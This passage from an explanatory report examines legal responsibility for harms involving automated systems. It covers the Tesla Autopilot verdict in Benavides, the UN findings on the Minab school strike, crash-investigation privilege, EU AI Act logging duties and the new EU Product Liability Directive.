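Tesla blamed McGee, who had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control. Angulo and the family of Benavides argued that Tesla let people use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, did too little to keep drivers attentive, and oversold the system. Their lawyer told the jury that even the name "Autopilot" showed Tesla was willing to mislead people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*. None of these arguments depends on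 whether the software misclassified the SUV.

The two sides also fought over the car's data. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that the car had sent Tesla a "collision snapshot" of video and sensor data within minutes of the crash and then deleted its own copy. Tesla said for years that it did not have this file. The plaintiffs hired a hacker, who recovered enough data from the car's Autopilot computer to show that the upload had happened, and Tesla then found the file on its own servers. A lawyer for Tesla admitted that the company had handled the matter clumsily but denied that it had hidden anything. Without the recovered data, the jury would have had much less evidence of what the car recorded before the impact.

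In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee 67 per cent. In Florida a defendant normally pays compensation only for its own share of the fault.

| | Full loss | Tesla's 33 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides's estate | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Total compensation | $129 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages | – | $200 million |
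| Tesla's total | – | $242.6 million |

Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the amounts in the right-hand column. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

The jury's 33 per cent is a judgement about fault and doesn't measure causation. If the crash would have been prevented by McGee paying attention, and also by Tesla blocking Autopilot on that road, then McGee's inattention and Tesla's failure to block Autopilot were both but-for causes. The measure of responsibility from Halpern and Pearl's framework would then give each a 1. No experiment could have produced the 33 per cent figure, though a test of how drivers behave under stricter attention monitoring could have informed it.

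Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement (Electrek, 2026). After the trial, it argued that the jury should not have heard Elon Musk's public claims about Autopilot. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026).

The case is now before the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports that in September the plaintiffs replied to Tesla that the jury heard enough evidence to find that Tesla misled McGee and that defects contributed to the crash. *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports that on 9 November Tesla was still arguing that McGee's recklessness, not a defect, caused the crash. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

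The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects that the verdict would oblige carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. This concern is understandable, but American courts have long accepted that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers responds that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

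The size of the punitive award is also disputed. The Washington Legal Foundation says in *Benavides v. Telsa, Inc* (2026) that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Three times Tesla's share of the compensation is about $128 million, which would reduce the total to about $170 million. Three times the full loss is $387 million, so a limit calculated that way would change nothing.

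Many cases never reach a jury. In April 2024, just before the trial, Tesla settled with the family of the driver who died in Mountain View. The terms are confidential, and no jury decided whether Autopilot's steering was defective. Juries had cleared Tesla in earlier Autopilot trials.

### State responsibility for Minab

No court has considered the Minab strike. The UN fact-finding mission's report is the most formal finding on responsibility so far, but the mission is not a judicial body and can't bring charges. It applied the standard of "reasonable grounds to believe", which is lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt.

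The mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, which doesn't mean that anyone knowingly aimed at a school. Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children* describes this as a finding of intent to strike a civilian target, but the mission's legal argument is about recklessness. US forces had not updated their database or confirmed that the building was military. According to The Business Times' *UN mission cites possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission considered this "more than mere negligence" because the United States knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and went ahead. The mission concluded that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime.

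The evidence that anyone was aware of the risk is the weakest part of this reasoning. The mission relied partly on public statements in which President Trump and Defence Secretary Hegseth dismissed rules meant to protect civilians. These may reflect a general attitude, but they don't show what the people who approved this target knew. CNN's report that senior commanders set aside alerts about old records would be stronger evidence if documents confirm it.

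Lawyers also disagree about whether recklessness is enough to convict. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge, while the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians. An officer who wrongly trusted Maven to catch outdated records might have been unaware of the risk, and so negligent rather than reckless. The more people trust such a system, the harder it may be to convict any of them, which is fairly close to the gap that Sparrow described.

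A state can be responsible for a violation even if no officer is found guilty. Under the Hague Convention of 1907, which the United States has ratified, a country at war is responsible for everything its armed forces do and may have to pay compensation for violations. A state can also breach its duty to take precautions without intending to. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that using outdated intelligence already showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. If the facts are as reported, the United States is therefore legally responsible for Minab, but nobody has been able to enforce that responsibility.

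The US government rejects the mission's findings. A White House spokeswoman said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the war, and the State Department said it gave the report no credibility, according to DT Next's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Voice of America's *Комісія ООН звинувачує США у можливих воєнних злочинах в Ірані* reports that the department also said protecting civilians was paramount and referred questions about military operations to the Pentagon. None of these replies addresses the evidence about the database. The head of CENTCOM came closer to doing so in May, when he conceded that the Pentagon's own inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, Shalev reports.

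UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026) records that the Human Rights Council discussed the report on 21 September. National or international courts could use the findings, but neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the International Criminal Court. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction for this conflict, but that would also expose its own officials to prosecution.

### Keeping investigation and blame apart

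People are less likely to talk openly to an investigator if a prosecutor or an opposing lawyer can use their answers. Safety investigators therefore try to keep their work out of court, but the protection has limits.

The statute that keeps NTSB reports out of civil suits for damages doesn't mention criminal trials. Under the NTSB's regulations, the parties to a lawsuit may use the factual reports of its specialists, but not the Board's own report, which contains the probable cause. A jury could therefore see the NTSB's measurements of a crash without its conclusion about the cause. NTSB staff may testify about facts they observed, but may not give expert opinions on who or what was to blame.

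This is a reasonable compromise, though juries must rely on experts hired by each side and do not hear the most independent opinion. The arrangement also depends on companies keeping quiet during an investigation. In April 2018 the NTSB removed Tesla from the Mountain View investigation because the company had published information about the crash before the agency had checked it. Tesla said it had withdrawn voluntarily so that it could speak to the public.

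Britain's Automated Vehicles Act creates a separate group of inspectors to investigate incidents involving self-driving vehicles. Under the Act, their purpose is to understand and reduce risks, not to establish blame or liability. They have legal powers to enter premises and demand information. The Act also makes it an offence for a company to give false or incomplete safety information when it seeks authorisation or answers the regulator, with a heavier penalty if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. The government plans to fully implement the Act in the second half of 2027, so nobody yet knows how well investigation without blame will work alongside these penalties.

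An aviation case suggests which investigation records British courts might release to the police. After an aircraft crashed at the 2015 Shoreham air show and killed 11 people, the police asked the High Court for material that air accident investigators held. The court released cockpit film but refused to release the pilot's statements, because pilots might stop speaking to investigators if the police could obtain what they said. Releasing film does not carry that risk, because a camera records the same pictures regardless of who later sees them. By the same logic, a court might release a car's sensor log but protect an engineer's interview.

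### Duties to report and keep records

Establishing responsibility often depends on records that companies had to make before the accident. In the United States, NHTSA's crash-reporting order also covers driverless cars, and NHTSA penalized Cruise under it. Companies originally had one day to report the most serious crashes. An amendment in force since June 2025 gives them five. The report describes the crash and lists the kinds of data available, such as video, but companies do not have to include which objects the software detected or how it labeled them.

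The EU's AI Act requires systems it calls high-risk to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Both the company that supplies such a system and the organisation that uses it must keep the logs they control for at least six months. That is short for an investigation that begins late. The dispute over Tesla's crash data, for instance, went on for years.

The Act lists what logs must contain only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. These logs must include the times of use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who checked the match. For other high-risk systems the requirement is general, so a company could perhaps meet it without storing the raw inputs needed for a replay.

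A supplier must also report a serious incident, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health, once it finds that its system caused the incident or probably did. It has 15 days from learning of the incident, or 10 if someone has died. It must then investigate, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the cause. This makes it more likely that investigators can still replay the version that failed.

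Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, including some in policing and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval. The reporting duty concerns high-risk systems, so it presumably has little effect before those dates.

Some of the most dangerous systems fall largely outside these duties. The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military purposes. It leaves most rules for cars to vehicle legislation, and most incident reporting for medical devices to medical device law. The AI Act would not have required logging in either a Patriot battery or Uber's test car.

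### The new EU Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. A car sold in November 2026 stays under the old rules even if it crashes in 2030, although a substantial software update might bring it under the new ones. The directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, and a person harmed by a defective product doesn't have to prove that its maker was negligent.

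The injured person still has to show a defect, the damage and a causal link between them. This is difficult if only the manufacturer has the logs, so the directive lets a court order disclosure once the claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can require the company to present the material in an understandable form. Without that requirement, a claimant could misread a log like Ford's, in which the word "moving" was only a default value.

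A court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The company fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to disclose.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal or foreseeable use.

The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but, even after receiving the evidence, faces excessive difficulties in proving it because of technical complexity. Suppose a patient's lawyers show that a sepsis model missed many similar patients but can't explain why it gave this patient a low score. The pattern might be enough for the court to presume a defect. The company can then rebut the presumption, for example with a replay showing that the hospital had sent the model the wrong patient's data.

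American courts are more cautious about missing evidence. When a party loses electronic records that it should have kept, a federal judge may tell the jury to presume the records were unfavorable to that party only if it meant to deprive the other side of them. Under the directive, the claimant would not have to prove intent. If a carmaker defied an order to hand over a crash recording, the court would presume a defect whether the company had hidden the file or failed to look for it properly.

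Unlike Florida law, the directive doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability to the injured person when a third party, such as a driver, was partly at fault. On the figures in Benavides, Tesla would owe the full $129 million in compensation instead of $42.6 million, and could then try to recover part of it from the driver. Tesla's total would still be lower than under Florida law, because the directive does not provide for punitive damages.

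These rules help people claim compensation, but they do not identify who deserves blame. They also leave out some people affected by errors. If police search a student at gunpoint after a false alarm, the student may have no claim under the directive unless the search causes physical or recognised psychological injury. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability law that would have made negligence easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

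### Trade secrets and military secrets

Companies can lawfully keep much of the evidence from the public. Under NHTSA's crash-reporting order, a company may ask the agency to treat three items as confidential: the version of the driving software, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the description of what happened. Tesla has often done so. The public database then shows that a crash took place but very little about the system's part in it.

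A software version may reveal something to competitors, but a plain account of a collision seems harder to justify as a trade secret. Courts can protect confidential material less drastically by letting the other side's experts examine it on condition that they don't share it. The EU directive also calls for courts to protect trade secrets this way. This can be enough to decide one claim, but it keeps the material from other victims and researchers, who learn even less if the parties settle.

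Military secrecy is harder to overcome because US law also shields the government from most lawsuits over combat. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Relatives sued the government and the companies that had built the ship's Aegis combat system, which they claimed was defective. In Koohi v. United States (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed both sets of claims because they arose from combat, without testing the evidence about Aegis. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian passengers, without admitting liability.

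The families of those killed in Minab would probably face the same obstacles in an American court. An account carried by Airwars describes an "accountability vacuum" in which even the number of missiles that hit the school and a complete list of the dead are still missing. Congress has more power than the families do. In June, senators tried to block Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon handed over its investigation (ABC News, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). In July, lawmakers again demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026).

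The House's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing the investigation, The Straits Times reports, and the Senate's draft also seeks to compel the report's release. Congressional negotiators were still working on a joint version in October. Officials say the investigation has been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon maintains that it is still going on.
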